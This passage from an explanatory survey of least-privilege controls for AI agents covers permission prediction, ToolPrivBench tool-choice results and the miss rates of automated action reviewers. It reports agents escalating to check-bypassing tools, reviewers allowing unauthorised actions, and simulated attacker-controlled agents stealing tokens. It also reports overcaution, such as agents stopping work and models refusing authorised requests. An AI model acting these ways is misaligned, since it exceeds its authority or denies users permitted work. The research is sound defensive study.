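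Making the small model stricter or looser mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. The strictest setting left 27% of tasks short of permissions they needed and the loosest 16%, but the loosest more than doubled the surplus permissions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, left only 11% of tasks short in the main comparison, but granted something unnecessary on 42% of them, compared with 23% for the small model.

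Some errors came from how the permissions were defined. A single permission to read the database covered both harmless and sensitive records, and it made up 34% of the weighted surplus. Noyan concluded that splitting such permissions would now help more than improving the model.

Noyan also tested bans on risky combinations of permissions, such as reading the database and contacting websites. If the prediction failed and agents fell back on their department's role, these bans would block between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions and lost one only because the role also included the other. Checking for the combination when the agent acts should avoid most of these blocks, but Noyan did not test that.

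*ceLLMate* (2025), a system for agents that use a web browser, gives the model an easier job. Website developers or other trusted parties write policies in advance, such as "view the shopping cart" or "buy if the total is below a limit". The model picks the smallest set that the task requires, and the user confirms it. On 209 shopping, travel and code-hosting tasks, each of three models picked exactly the right policies at least 94% of the time.

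That is a stricter test than counting the tasks that lacked a permission they needed, because one extra policy also counts as a mistake. But the researchers had rewritten the tasks to name the website and include realistic limits, which made them clearer than many real requests. The models still sometimes granted too few permissions and sometimes too many. When a task required creating a list on a shopping site and then renaming it, one model allowed only the creation. When a task required creating a GitHub repository, a model could add permissions for optional settings that the user had not mentioned.

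Even the right policy can allow too much. An agent allowed to check out a cart worth less than $50 could check out two $49 carts, unless the policy also limits the number of purchases.

Predicting file access for programming tasks appears to be harder. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) had models list the files an agent could read, change or run in each of 120 tasks. Even leading models withheld access that the tasks needed and granted access that they didn't need, according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026).

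When a request is vague, software can refuse it or ask the user. ceLLMate grants nothing if the user hasn't said which website to use, while PAuth, designed by Sharma and colleagues, asks. Both avoid guessing, but they leave work for the user. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system prevents.

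### Choosing a less powerful tool

An agent often has several tools that could do the same job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) used ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios, to test which ones agents choose. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to update an employee's manager. Three tools do this through the normal personnel system. Three others are more powerful and bypass its checks, for example by writing directly to the employee database. All six can complete the task, but the ordinary tools may first return a temporary error.

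The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 65% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and below 10% for the three models with the lowest rates.

Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios; in 13 it did so after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two. Some administrators reacted to SELinux refusals in much the same way, by installing a broad rule.

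Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably make it less likely to choose more powerful tools than it needed. One existing method cut a small Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 42% to 7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50% to 61%. Yang, Bu and colleagues therefore trained models to prefer less powerful tools, first on examples of good choices and then in simulations that rewarded finishing with ordinary tools and penalised switching to more powerful ones too early. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell to 27%, with little change in its general abilities.

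Such training may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. Tu and Tu trained a small model on 1,500 tasks of their own, and the share of test runs in which it used excessive access fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. But the model's rate on ToolPrivBench hardly changed, going from 45.2% to 45.0%. After 400 more training tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench, that rate fell to 38%. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege reduced it to 27%.

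An easier remedy is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added labels such as "administer, cost 9/10" to the tools in ToolPrivBench and tested eight models. These privilege labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while labels giving each tool's response time did not reduce them. The table shows the model with the largest reduction, Qwen3.5-397B.

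| Outcome, share of scenarios | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| Used one only after trying all ordinary ones | 38.8% | 53.9% | 43.6% | 36.4% |
| Finished without a powerful tool | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Did not finish | 4.0% | 5.5% | 7.0% | 9.6% |

With labels alone, the model mostly delayed using powerful tools instead of avoiding them, as did most models that improved. The later uses were still unnecessary, because every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. The instruction told agents to retry at the same level of privilege, which probably explains why it helped more of them finish safely.

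Even without help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made over-privileged choices in only 1.5% of scenarios, but it completed just 20% of all scenarios. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That is safe, but measuring only over-privileged choices would not show how much work it left undone.

### Judging each action

In automated review, a second model receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action before the action runs. It allows the action, or blocks it and returns a reason so the agent can look for another way. Routine steps such as reading a file usually skip the review, and repeated blocks stop the agent or bring in a person.

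Such a reviewer can make two kinds of mistake:

miss rate = unauthorised actions allowed ÷ all unauthorised actions

false-block rate = authorised actions blocked ÷ all authorised actions

Anthropic's March figures for Claude Code show how the two trade off. A fast first check errs toward blocking, and a slower second check reviews what the first flags. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 100 are unauthorised.

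| | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Unauthorised actions allowed | 7 of 100 | 17 of 100 |
| False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Authorised actions blocked | 842 of 9,900 | 40 of 9,900 |

The second check lets through 10 more unauthorised actions but avoids about 800 wrongful blocks. Users had authorised about a third of the 123 actions it still blocks.

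The miss rate also depends on which actions the developer tests. OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe. The developers' own documents give these rates:

| Source | Test cases | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
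| Anthropic, March | 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April | Invented actions that went beyond the request | 9.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April | Invented prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% |
| Anthropic, August | Synthetic attacks, after improvements to the reviewer | 7% |

The 17% is the only rate in the table from real work, but it comes from just 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. OpenAI's reviewer had a false-block rate of 0.9%, measured on requests that users had approved, though some of those blocks may have been correct.

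Outside researchers found much higher miss rates with ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of Claude Code, reports a rate of up to 81%, as cited by Tu and Tu. More than a third of the actions in that test never reached the reviewer.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks in November to find out why. In one, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows the agent to delete only that user's files, but the request doesn't mention this limit. The reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that broke such limits.

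Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added a sentence stating the limits, for example that the agent could delete only Alex's files from a certain project and environment. They had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, limits stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, limits stated |
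|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of mistake, whereas making a reviewer more cautious usually reduces one kind and increases the other. (Claude Code's original miss rate differs from the earlier 54% because the reviewer judged the actions a second time.) Switching to a stronger model did not reliably help. One stronger model missed only 1 of 24 unauthorised actions, but only because it declined to give verdicts and the product treated each missing verdict as a block.

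The three agents also did better when they repeated the tasks with the limits stated. None proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs, and the share of tasks that Claude Code left in the correct final state rose from 25% to 94%.

These results are close to a best case, because the researchers took the limits from the answer key and the benchmark is deliberately ambiguous. In practice, somebody has to know the limits and remember to state them. But eight short statements covered all 128 tasks, and writing them is far less work than setting permissions for each task.

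Anthropic's review of its own misses points to the same difficulty. In most of the cases it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

More information about authority can also make models too cautious. *SudoBench* (2026) tested ten models on pairs of requests, one authorised and one not. In cases involving planted instructions, models with full information about authorisation refused 92% of the unauthorised requests but carried out only 54% of the authorised ones. Some misread the list of their permissions.

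### A fallible reviewer or fixed limits?

Developers who accept a fallible automated reviewer compare it with what people do without one. Anthropic's reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than its 1,053 testers did, and many users had turned off permission prompts. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version made automated review the default mode on every plan.

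A reviewer can also consider what the user wanted. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The reviewer blocked the attempt because the role didn't match the request. A fixed rule could have blocked that role for everyone, but not based on whether a particular request justified it.

Supporters of fixed limits object that a reviewer's judgement can always be wrong. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that better detection can reduce risks but never eliminate them, so explicit constraints should determine what an agent can do. It recommends permissions based on the task, checks that run outside the model, and credentials that last for a single operation.

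The best evidence for this position comes from *ceLLMate*. It tested programs written to behave like an agent entirely under an attacker's control, with goals such as deleting projects and stealing access tokens. The policy for the user's task allowed only reading and commenting on GitLab issues, and it blocked all 12 attacks without anyone having to recognise them as attacks.

That test included only actions outside the policy. An agent with permission to comment could still post something harmful, because ceLLMate doesn't check what comments contain. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* also acknowledges that nobody has tested how well such designs work in software repositories. Fixed limits can interfere with legitimate work too, as Noyan's results show. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under strict company security policies and found that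 the effects on performance and cost varied by model.

Evidence for one reviewer may not apply to another. In the evaluation where no prompt injection succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with its own reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues say their system should not be treated as a guarantee of security, and that it gives up the predictability of traditional controls to allow more flexible decisions.

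Codex combines fixed limits with an automatic reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent works in a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network, and the reviewer decides in place of the user only when the agent asks to exceed those limits. In an example from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

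A fixed limit works best for actions that no legitimate task requires, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Deleting files is harder to limit this way because only some tasks require it. Someone has to state which files the agent may delete, or leave a reviewer to guess.
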